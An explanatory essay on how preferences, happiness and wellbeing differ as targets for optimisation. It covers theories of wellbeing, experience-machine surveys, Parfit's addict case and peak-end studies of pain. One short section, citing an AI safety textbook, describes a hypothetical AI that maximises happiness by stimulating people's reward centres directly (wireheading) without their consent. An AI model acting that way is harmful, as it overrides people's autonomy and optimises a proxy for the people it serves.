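# Preferences, wellbeing and happiness as targets for optimisation, and why giving people what they say they want can leave them worse off

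## What preferences, wellbeing and happiness are

A government, company or software designer trying to do people good might aim to satisfy their preferences or to increase their wellbeing or happiness. A person has a preference when they want one thing more than another. Happiness is the balance of a person's pleasant and unpleasant feelings over time. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them, whatever that turns out to consist of. Philosophers have argued about wellbeing since Plato, economists have based their theory of the consumer on preferences, and psychologists have spent the last few decades learning to measure happiness.

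Most of the time nobody needs to tell preferences, happiness and wellbeing apart. A hungry woman who orders soup wants it, enjoys it and is better off for eating it. The differences matter when somebody tries to maximise one of them. Engineers who maximise the minutes people spend watching videos and officials who maximise the score people give their own lives may both believe they are helping, but they are working on different quantities, and a change that raises one can lower another.

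### Preferences: revealed, stated and idealised

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a particular person and ranks one thing against another. Liking coffee more than tea is a preference, but simply liking coffee is not.

Economists usually add two conditions. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. Someone who meets both conditions can rank a list of options, and an economist can then give each option a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for options she prefers. The numbers represent only her ranking, which 1, 2 and 3 describe as well as 1, 2 and 300 do. They therefore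 can't show how much more she likes the top option, or whether she likes it more than her neighbour does.

A revealed preference is what an observer infers that a person wants from her choices and actions. A stated preference is what she says she wants or approves of, in a survey, a rating or a request. The two can differ. For example, a smoker may tell his doctor that he wants to stop, then buy a packet on the way home.

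Either can also rest on a mistake. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues describe a thirsty man who reaches for a glass of liquid soap, believing it is lemonade. He wants what is in the glass, but drinking it will do him no good. To deal with such mistakes, philosophers who base wellbeing on preferences mostly use idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if fully informed and thinking clearly. Economists have mostly worked with choices. Nobody can observe an idealised preference, so anybody who appeals to one is guessing what the person would want if better informed.

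### Happiness as feeling, life satisfaction as judgement

The word "happiness" has two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates. It can mean a state of mind, or a life that goes well for the person leading it, which is the same as wellbeing. Using the word only in the first sense leaves open how much happiness matters to a good life, which the second sense settles by definition.

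Even when happiness means a state of mind, it is easy to confuse with life satisfaction, which is a person's overall judgement of their own life. Philosophers illustrate the difference with a suffering artist who is satisfied with her life but unhappy. She is miserable most days, does not much mind being miserable, and wholeheartedly affirms the life she has. A person can also be cheerful but think he has wasted his years.

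Official surveys measure life satisfaction and feelings separately. In the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which recommends wording to national statistics offices, the life satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. The questions on feelings cover how happy, worried, calm or sad the person was yesterday, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). The notes for interviewers explain that the satisfaction question is meant to elicit a considered evaluation, not the respondent's current emotional state. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) adds a third component, the sense that what one does is worthwhile, and reports that close to 90% of member countries were collecting life satisfaction data by 2023. Researchers and newspapers often call life satisfaction scores "happiness" too, so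 it helps to check which question people answered.

### Three families of theories of wellbeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes wellbeing as what is ultimately good for a person, as friendship may be, rather than what is useful for getting something else, as money is. What is good for a person can differ from what is morally good. Giving a kidney to a stranger, for example, is admirable but may leave the giver worse off. The standard classification sorts theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

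According to hedonism, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure here includes enjoying a novel and the satisfaction of solving a problem, as well as the pleasures of food and sex. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held the simplest version, in which a pleasant experience adds more to a life the more intense it is and the longer it lasts. John Stuart Mill argued that quality matters too, because some pleasures are by their nature worth more than others. Hedonists also believe that pleasant experiences are good for people because they are pleasant.

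According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it, whether or not the person feels anything as a result. So a father who wants his daughter to flourish abroad is better off when she does, even if he never hears about it. Versions of the theory differ over which desires count. A present desire theory counts the ones a person has now. A comprehensive theory considers desires across the whole life, and may give priority to those about the life's overall shape. An informed desire theory counts what the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts, so it relies on the idealised preferences described above.

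Objective list theories hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a person's life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The list can include pleasure, as long as it is not the only item, and autonomy, which is living one's own life reflectively. Some defenders give a single reason why the items belong on the list: perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, say that each one develops human nature. Other defenders see no need for a common reason. Hybrid versions hold that something makes a life better only if it is worthwhile and the person enjoys or wants it.

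All three families of theories have well-known counterexamples, the most famous being the experience machine. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, points out that hedonism is based on feelings and desire theories on wants, but none of the traditional theories is based on life satisfaction, which is a person's judgement of their own life. Social scientists still often treat life satisfaction as if it were wellbeing.

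### One evening, scored four ways

Suppose a woman gets home at eight with the evening free. She can scroll through short videos, watch a film she saved last month, or ring her sister, whose husband is ill. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Chance that she clicks on it | How much she says she wants it (0–10) | How pleasant she would feel, on average (0–10) | What an objective list would count (0–10) |
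|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | **70%** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| The saved film | 20% | **8** | **7** | 5 |
| A call to her sister | 10% | 6 | 4 | **8** |

She clicks most on the videos, which are one tap away when she is tired. If surveyed at breakfast, she would have named the film, which would also give her the most pleasant evening. The call would be difficult, but it ranks first on any list that includes close relationships. So the videos rank first by revealed preference, the film by happiness, and the call by wellbeing on an objective list. The columns have no common unit, so adding them across a row would be meaningless.

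The table leaves out her idealised preference because no click or survey answer records it. She might choose the call if she knew how each evening would turn out, and that her sister would otherwise spend hers alone. The table also leaves out life satisfaction, because one evening would hardly change it. The 8 in the last column does not justify locking her video app. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, and a person can hold a demanding view of the good life while opposing all interference with how others live.

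### From pleasure to choice, and back to feeling

Bentham wanted governments to aim at happiness. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he called pain and pleasure mankind's "two sovereign masters" and wrote that a government measure is right when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than reduce it. In the method he sets out in the fourth chapter, the legislator considers each person affected and values every pleasure and pain the measure brings them, at first and later on, by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. The legislator then subtracts each person's pains from their pleasures and adds up the results for everyone. Bentham conceded that nobody would do this before every decision, but thought legislators should keep the method in view.

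Early economists adopted Bentham's scheme. Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, used Bentham's list to treat pleasure and pain as quantities, but economists had no instrument to measure them. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wished for a "hedonimeter" that would read off people's feelings. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, recounts that by the early twentieth century scientists had also stopped accepting introspection as a form of observation, which made a theory built on private feelings look unscientific. Hands presents this as the standard story and disputes parts of it, but the overall move away from such theories is clear.

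Economists realised that to predict what a consumer will buy, they need only know how she ranks the things she can afford. Any rescaling of her utility that keeps the order predicts the same purchases. Vilfredo Pareto made the case for rankings, and John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen developed it further in 1934. Four years later, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. If she buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that she prefers A. If prices then change so that she can no longer afford A and buys B, an economist may conclude that she is worse off without asking her how she feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, most economists continued to think of preferences as something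 in the mind.

Bronsteen and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher L. W. Sumner, say that preferences started out as a stand-in for happiness, because policymakers cared about people's happiness but could only see their choices. Over the century, economists and philosophers forgot that reasoning and came to regard satisfying preferences as wellbeing itself.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped to bring feeling back into the concept of utility. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. It gives the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them.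 The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility, and his choices would not reveal that difference.

Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility. They held that it can't be measured, and that it doesn't need to be, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. The toaster example is a reply to the second reason, and Kahneman and colleagues argued that people with normal memories make the same kind of error. They replied to the first reason that reports of pleasure and pain behave much like reports of loudness or warmth, because they rise and fall regularly with the physical stimulus, in a pattern that is similar from person to person.

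They also gave a rule for adding feelings up. Write u(t) for how good or bad a person feels at moment t, with zero for neutral. The total experienced utility of an episode is then the area under the curve:

total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

The rule multiplies the intensity of each feeling by its duration and adds the results, so twenty minutes at +2 followed by ten minutes at −3 comes to 40 − 30 = 10. It follows from three assumptions: adding a neutral period doesn't change the total, making any moment better never lowers the total, and raising the feeling by the same amount for the same length of time in each of two episodes doesn't change how they rank. The rule is a modern version of Bentham's intensity and duration, but Kahneman and colleagues did not claim that feeling is all that matters, only that the rule applies where somebody has already judged feeling to be a relevant standard.

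### Optimising a proxy, and reading a standard deviation

A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of what they care about, as economists once used choices in place of happiness. Whether a given number is a proxy therefore depends on one's theory of wellbeing. For a hedonist, a purchase is indirect evidence of pleasure, but for somebody who thinks a good life consists in getting what one chooses, it is close to wellbeing itself.

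Optimising a proxy means changing things in whatever way raises the measured number. This can go wrong, as the invented evening shows. Across a hundred such evenings with all three options in front of her, the woman would watch videos on 70, watch the film on 20 and ring her sister on 10, for an average feeling of 5.3 and an average list score of 2.5. A program that recommends one option a night to maximise the chance of a click will recommend the videos every time. If she follows its recommendations, her average feeling falls to 5 and her list score to 1, while the program does better than ever on its own measure. With other numbers, the clicks might have picked out her best evening. Researchers have to measure case by case how far a proxy differs from what it stands for.

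When they do, they often report the result in standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from it. In one hospital study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, colonoscopies (bowel examinations) lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. A new technique that cut the average by 13 minutes would have an effect of 1 SD, and one that cut it by 1.3 minutes would have an effect of 0.1 SD.

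Standard deviations (SD) allow comparison between measures in different units, such as minutes of pain and points on a mood questionnaire. Where scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, a gain of 0.5 SD to about the 69th, and a full SD to the 84th. However, the size of a standard deviation depends on how much the group varies. At a hospital where the length of procedures had a standard deviation of only 5 minutes, the same saving of 1.3 minutes would be 0.26 SD. An average effect also doesn't show how the gains were distributed. An effect of 0.1 SD may mean that everybody's mood improved slightly, or that one person in ten improved by a full standard deviation and the other nine didn't change.

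## The experience machine and other tests of theories of wellbeing

Philosophers test a theory of wellbeing by describing a life that the theory rates highly and asking whether it is a good life for the person living it. If most people think it isn't, either the theory or their reaction is mistaken. The most famous of these tests is an argument against hedonism.

### Nozick's machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose your experiences in advance, but once inside you don't know that a machine is producing them. Nozick asked whether you should plug in. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, friendly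 beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

Hedonism implies that the machine would make your life go better if it made you feel better. Nozick expected most people to refuse anyway. He concluded that people want to do things and be a certain way, as well as to have the experience of it. The argument works equally well against any other theory on which only states of mind matter. Desire theories seem to avoid this objection, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by merely having the experience of writing one. However, a few people want to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that the machine would be good for them.

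Most people's preference for reality does not prove that reality is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality makes a life better. The argument is convincing only if other explanations of people's answers are worse, and experimenters have tested several of these explanations since 2010.

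### Surveys that change the story

One explanation is that people don't follow the instructions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2010) tested for it by reversing the story in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* Students imagined learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and chose whether to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some were told nothing about their real life, some that they were in a maximum security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

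Weijers objected that this only reverses the bias, since the machine is now the status quo. He asked instead about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also used Boris's case, but made the two lives on offer equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, offered people a permanent place in a machine in the year 2062. In a second version, all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, so anyone who refused would never be in contact with them again.

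| Version of the story | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, real life rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| Offer in 2062 | 140 | 42% |
| Offer in 2062, family and friends already in machines | 101 | 68% |

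Hedonists can use the reversed story to explain away the refusals. Half of the students would not leave a simulation even for a millionaire's life, which suggests that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. If so, the people who refused Nozick's machine may also have been holding on to the life they knew. But de Brigard's groups were so small that the gap between 46% and 50% is a single student.

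Status quo bias also explains only part of the difference between responses to Nozick's original scenario and to Weijers's first Boris story. Weijers splits this gap of about 40 percentage points into three steps. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12. Even if status quo bias explains all of the last two steps, the other 16 points have some other cause.

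Attachment to particular people may also matter. When the scenario also put family and friends in machines, acceptance of the 2062 offer rose from 42% to 68%. This supports hedonism less than it seems to, because the machine supplied enhanced versions of the same people. Somebody who stays outside to be with her real sister cares about more than how her sister's company feels. She might be acting from duty, though. The survey told people to ignore the effects on others, but they may not have managed to.

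Rowland's version is the cleanest test because happiness is the same in the machine and in reality. Of the 81 people, 73 chose reality for Boris, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine was safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the lack of an "it makes no difference" option a serious mistake. Rowland replies that people who thought it made no difference would have split about evenly between the two answers, and that only one of the 73 mentioned wanting such an option. A harder problem is that Boris loses no happiness by being in reality, so someone almost sure that hedonism is true could still choose reality for him in case they are wrong.

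Rowland's interpretation, that people think reality makes a life better but pleasure matters more, fits most of the results. It would explain why people give up reality to avoid prison, are divided when their real life is luxurious, and choose reality when doing so wouldn't make them less happy. If this view is right, hedonism is false, but a sufficiently pleasant machine would still make a person's life better overall.

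Hedonists can also reply that the belief that games and friendships matter in themselves is widespread because it is useful, even though it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this their best reply. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because it is hard to become absorbed in a game while checking whether you are enjoying it. People who hold the belief will therefore enjoy games and friendships more. This may be right, but a hedonist could say the same about almost any counterexample, so it defends the theory without giving a reason to accept it.

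### Stimulating the brain directly

People can refuse to enter Nozick's machine, but a system with happiness as its target might not ask them. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, discusses an AI that maximises happiness by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly, known as wireheading. Unlike Nozick's machine, such a system would not need to simulate experiences like writing a novel or making a friend. The textbook's objection is that most people don't think of wireheading as wellbeing, and that happiness leaves out other important things, such as autonomy.

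A strict hedonist can't object on those grounds if the stimulation is pleasant, but it might not be. A note in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* mentions the work of the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that the brain can produce wanting without liking. Electrodes could therefore leave people craving more stimulation without enjoying it. A system that measured happiness by activity in the reward centres would record this as a success.

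### The stranger, the addict and the man who counts grass

The usual objection to desire theories is that people can get what they want and be no better off. Derek Parfit gave two of the standard cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you come to want strongly for him to be cured. You never see him again, and when he is cured years later, you never hear about it. On an unrestricted desire theory, your life has gone better because your desire was fulfilled. Parfit thought this implausible.

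The philosopher Mark Overvold suggested counting only desires for things that cannot happen unless you exist at the time. This rules out the stranger's cure, but it also rules out a fan's desire for her team to win, which may matter to her more than anything in her own life. Heathwood considers requiring that people be aware of getting what they want. The fan then benefits when she sees the result, and you don't benefit from the cure. But the requirement also implies that a husband's affair does his wife no harm if she never finds out and it affects nothing else she cares about. Many people who reject the experience machine will also reject this implication.

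In Parfit's other case, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. After that, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The drug is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but going more than an hour without it is very painful. He guarantees you a lifetime supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each morning's craving has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 4 every day. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, accepting earns you 10 − 4 = 6 points a day. Parfit believed that few people would accept. Such a theory implies that you can benefit people by giving them strong desires that are easy to satisfy.

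Parfit's solution was to count only global desires, which are about a person's whole life or a large part of it. You don't want the life of an addict, so on his view the offer is bad for you. Other philosophers would count only the desires that people want to have. Heathwood objects that animals, and people who never reflect on their desires, would then have little or no wellbeing. L. W. Sumner, who is not a desire theorist, separates finding something appealing from merely being disposed to get it, and thinks only the first has a plausible connection with wellbeing. The addict is disposed to inject the drug every morning but doesn't find it appealing. If Sumner is right, a record of people's choices isn't enough to show that they benefit, because it doesn't show whether they found what they chose appealing.

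John Rawls described a case that is difficult for desire theories in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A gifted man's aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He can want this all his life, be glad that he wants it and find it deeply appealing. Some desire theorists accept that counting grass is the best life for him, but add that others may still criticise it on moral or aesthetic grounds. Anyone who finds this unbelievable probably thinks that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, whatever the man himself thinks.

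### Learning to want less

People can also come to want little because they have never had much. A person who can't get something may stop wanting it without ever deciding to. The philosopher Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen, in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), pointed to beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme reached them.

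If wellbeing is getting what you want, people who adapt to deprivation by wanting less become better off, and a government could help them by lowering their expectations. Hedonism has a similar difficulty, since giving up hope can also make people feel better. Yet adapting is often sensible, as when a pianist loses the use of a hand and comes to love teaching. The problem in Nussbaum's case seems to be that the women lacked food, which is bad for them on almost any objective list theory. A desire theorist would instead say that they would have wanted more if they had known what was possible.

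### What a better-informed person would want

Richard Brandt developed that idea in 1979. He counted only desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the appeal of this approach. An orphan brought up in a monastery can remain a monk or become a cook or a gardener outside. He chooses to stay, with no idea what the other lives are like. On Brandt's approach, his choice determines what is good for him only if he would still make it once he knew what those lives were like.

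But what you would enjoy if you were well informed may not benefit you as you are now. James Griffin pointed out that somebody who gave him caviar would be doing him no favour, even if he would love it after training his palate. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by appealing to what your fully informed self would want for you as you actually are. Griffin's fully informed self could like caviar and still want the actual Griffin to have something else.

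But an adviser who knew everything might find your ignorance pathetic and wish you ill. Richard Arneson considered stipulating that the adviser's sole aim is your wellbeing, but Heathwood finds this circular because it defines what is good for you as whatever someone who wants what is good for you would want you to have.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted in the 1990s that anybody could be fully informed in the required way. Sobel's example is an Amish life led in ignorance of the alternatives. The adviser would have to experience that life without knowing about other lives to learn what it is like from the inside, but she needs to know about other lives to compare it with them. Living the lives one after another doesn't solve the problem, because each would change how she experienced the next. Rosati added that absorbing so much information might change the adviser so much that her preferences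 would carry no authority for the person she was advising.

These objections barely affect modest uses of the idea. We can tell that the thirsty man would not want the liquid soap without imagining him fully informed. The objections are more serious when officials or engineers claim to know what people would want after a complete change of outlook, because most of the answer will have to come from their own opinions.

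### Life satisfaction as a kind of desire theory

*Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2020) argues that the life satisfaction theory of wellbeing was already one of the standard theories, because it is the same as Parfit's global desire theory. Plant says the reason to base wellbeing on life satisfaction is the belief that each person decides what makes their own life go well. People also decide their own global desires, by reflecting on which of their wants matter for their life overall. If a man's only global desires are to run a marathon and to fall in love, and he cares about both equally, then his life satisfaction is the average of how far he has achieved each.

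The philosopher Dan Haybron distinguishes desire satisfaction from life satisfaction on the grounds that desires are satisfied when you get what you want, while life satisfaction requires only that you think you have. Plant replies that both theories have versions that require you to actually get what you want and versions that require only that you think you have. Sumner's life satisfaction theory, for instance, excludes satisfaction based on false information, so a woman content with a husband who is secretly unfaithful may not be doing well.

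Plant then raises two objections to the combined theory. The first is that if people are the authorities on how well their lives are going, they can make their lives go perfectly just by deciding that their lives are perfect, which Plant calls automaximisation. Requiring the judgement to be informed and free of manipulation would not prevent this, because a person can meet those conditions and still choose an absurdly easy standard. The second is that dogs cannot judge their lives as a whole, so the theory implies that they have no wellbeing and that setting fire to a dog would not make its life go worse.

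Both objections are strong, but the claim that the two theories are identical is less secure. Haybron also notes that people may be satisfied with a life they think is going badly, because it could be worse. Plant answers that a life satisfaction theorist can define the judgement as one about how well life is going. This makes the theory defensible, but the standard survey question is about satisfaction, so people's answers may not match the judgement Plant has in mind.

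### Are objective lists arbitrary or alienating?

Objective list theories handle the grass-counter and the malnourished women easily, but their proponents disagree about what belongs on the list. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, proposes friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. The two lists share only friendship and achievement. Critics say such lists are arbitrary without a principle for deciding what to include.

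Reichlin offers a set of tests for what belongs on an objective list of goods. Something qualifies if most people want it most of the time, if most who get it welcome it even when they hadn't wanted it, if the satisfaction lasts, if people can come to appreciate a benefit they had overlooked, and if they miss it badly when they lose it. Health does well on the last test, since people barely notice it until they fall ill. Revenge fails because the satisfaction is brief. The tests are useful, but they leave plenty to judgement. Reichlin accepts stamp collecting as an achievement and rejects counting grass because the goal must have "a recognisable place in human life", but deciding which goals have such a place is close to deciding what belongs on the list.

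The other charge is that objective lists are alienating. Railton thought it intolerable to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage him in any way, yet a list can count friendship as good for a hermit who has no interest in it. Reichlin replies that most people who try the listed goods come to value them, but admits that a few may not. Fletcher points out that hedonism has the same feature. According to hedonism, an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul is better off for feeling it. Fletcher also observes that friendship partly consists of caring about the friend, so nobody can have it while remaining indifferent. The hermit could still reasonably ask why he should want a friend. On hybrid theories, friendship is good for him only if he enjoys or wants it, which answers his question but rules out saying that he is missing anything now.

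### Can satisfying stated preferences reduce wellbeing?

The theories differ on what a good life is, but under almost all of them, giving people what they say they want can leave them worse off. The table gives one way this could happen under each. Thought experiments can't show how often it does happen.

| Theory | How satisfying a stated preference could reduce wellbeing | Example |
|---|---|---|
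| Hedonism | It brings more pain than pleasure | A man asks for another bottle of wine and is ill all the next day |
| Desire theory, present desires only | The statement misreports the desire, or the thing requested doesn't bring what the person wants | A guest politely asks for more food when he wants to stop eating |
| Desire theory, desires over a whole life | It frustrates stronger or more numerous desires later | A woman eats a pie that makes her ill |
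| Idealised preferences | The person would not want it if informed | A thirsty man asks for the glass of soap |
| Global desires or life satisfaction | It conflicts with what the person wants for their life overall | Parfit's addict asks for the next injection |
| Objective list | It displaces something on the list | A man gives up his friends to count grass |
| Hybrid | It displaces something worthwhile that the person would have enjoyed | A student drops a course she was enjoying to have more free time |

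Even under theories that treat people's actual desires as authoritative, giving people what they say they want can leave them worse off, because a statement is only evidence of a desire. If a guest accepts a second helping only to be polite, serving it frustrates his actual preference. People also say what they think is respectable, or what they think the questioner hopes to hear.

A person can report a desire accurately and still be wrong about whether satisfying it will achieve her aim. Suppose a patient with a cold asks for antibiotics only because she wants to get well. Antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. Heathwood notes that desire theorists usually count only what people want for its own sake, so on their view getting the tablets does not in itself benefit her. If the tablets upset her stomach, they take her further from what she wants.

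Desires can also conflict over time. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so eating it is good for him in one respect. But it frustrates his later desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike, so he is worse off overall. This explanation uses only his actual desires, present and future, and needs no idealised preference. It isn't available to a theorist who counts only present desires. That theory also faces a problem with a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a boy is so furious with his mother that he wants, for the moment, to shoot himself. It is hard to believe that his life would go best if he did.

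Even if we count all of a person's desires, it may be unclear which request to honour. Suppose a man has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, and makes a friend promise not to let him back out. That morning he is terrified and begs to stay at home. The friend should let him if the fear is all that matters, but he may be better off jumping if he would spend years regretting that he stayed at home.

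## The cold-water experiment and mistaken predictions of feeling

The amnesiac with two toasters had forgotten the shock, but in one experiment, students with ordinary memories chose to repeat the more painful of two experiences.

### Choosing the longer trial

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues paid 32 male students at the University of California $10 each to hold their hands in cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in moderately painful 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. Nobody told the students that the trials would differ, and some did the long one first. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter asked each student which of the first two he wanted to repeat.

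Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial. Anyone trying to minimise their pain would have chosen the short one. In a repeat of the experiment, 24 of 37 people also chose the long trial, which brings the total across both experiments to two thirds.

During each trial the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average was about 8.4 after a minute in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 points in the last 30 seconds of the long one. The scores below are invented but roughly follow that pattern.

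| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort in each ten seconds | 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 |
| Total (each score × 10 seconds, added up) | 450 | **650** |
| Average of the worst and last scores | **8** | 7 |
| Average of all the scores | **7.5** | 7.2 |

A trial's total discomfort is the area under the curve of discomfort over time, as in Kahneman's formula for experienced utility. The long trial contains everything in the short one plus another 30 unpleasant seconds, so its total is higher whatever the exact scores are.

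Kahneman and colleagues explained the students' choices by how people remember an episode. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience by roughly averaging its most intense and last moments. They give little weight to how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect. In the table, both trials have the same worst moment, but the long one ends at 6 instead of 8, so a student would remember it as milder.

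The differences between students fit this explanation. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. The other 11, who felt little or no improvement, split six to five in favour of the short trial. Most students knew the long trial had lasted longer, yet on average they rated it as causing less discomfort overall. One student muttered that the choice they had made didn't seem to make much sense.

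A person could sensibly accept 30 seconds of milder pain in exchange for a better memory. Kahneman and colleagues doubted that the students were making this trade, because none of them mentioned any benefit that justified the extra pain. They also believed that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have taken it, though they didn't test this.

The result is awkward for anyone who relies on informed preferences, because people usually learn more from trying something than from hearing about it, yet here trying both options leads them to choose the more painful one. If a doctor described two versions of a painful procedure, few patients would ask for the longer one, but most patients who had been through both would choose it.

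### Colonoscopies with a gentler ending

In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman reported the same pattern among hospital patients. They studied 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which uses shock waves to break up kidney stones. Patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and later judged how much they had suffered in total. Those judgements closely followed the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad.

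In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tested whether doctors could improve patients' memory of a colonoscopy by changing how it ended. They randomly divided 682 patients into two groups. In one group, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than having it move. These patients reported less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 out of 10, against 4.9).

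The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory of a procedure, but unlike in the cold-water experiment, the patients who remembered less pain had probably not suffered more. The modified procedure lasted 27.6 minutes on average and the usual one 26.8, while average pain was 3.5 and 3.7. Multiplying pain by minutes gives a total of about 97 for the modified procedure and 99 for the usual one.

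The doctors wanted patients to have better memories of the examination so that they would return for further ones, which can catch cancer early. Over about five years, 53% of the modified group and 48% of the others returned, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the modified group, but the plausible range was 2% to 96%.

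Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts that prolonging a procedure can make patients more likely to return, but still objects to it. Extra minutes of discomfort would probably matter to patients, so a doctor who adds them without asking is making the patient's decision for them. Asking first might spoil the effect, but nobody has tested this.

### Peak, end or average?

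Later research supports duration neglect more strongly than a special role for the peak and the end. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's overall judgement of an experience and its peak and end, where 1 is a perfect match. Duration had almost no effect on these judgements, but the average of all the moments predicted them about as well as the peak and end did.

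An average doesn't depend on duration either, and in the invented scores above the long trial also has the better average. Peaks, ends and averages tend to rise and fall together, which makes them hard to separate. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) gave 401 students a tiring series of sums that lasted longer for some groups than others. Remembered discomfort correlated strongly with the peak (0.84), the end (0.76) and the average (0.86), but hardly at all with the length of the task (−0.03).

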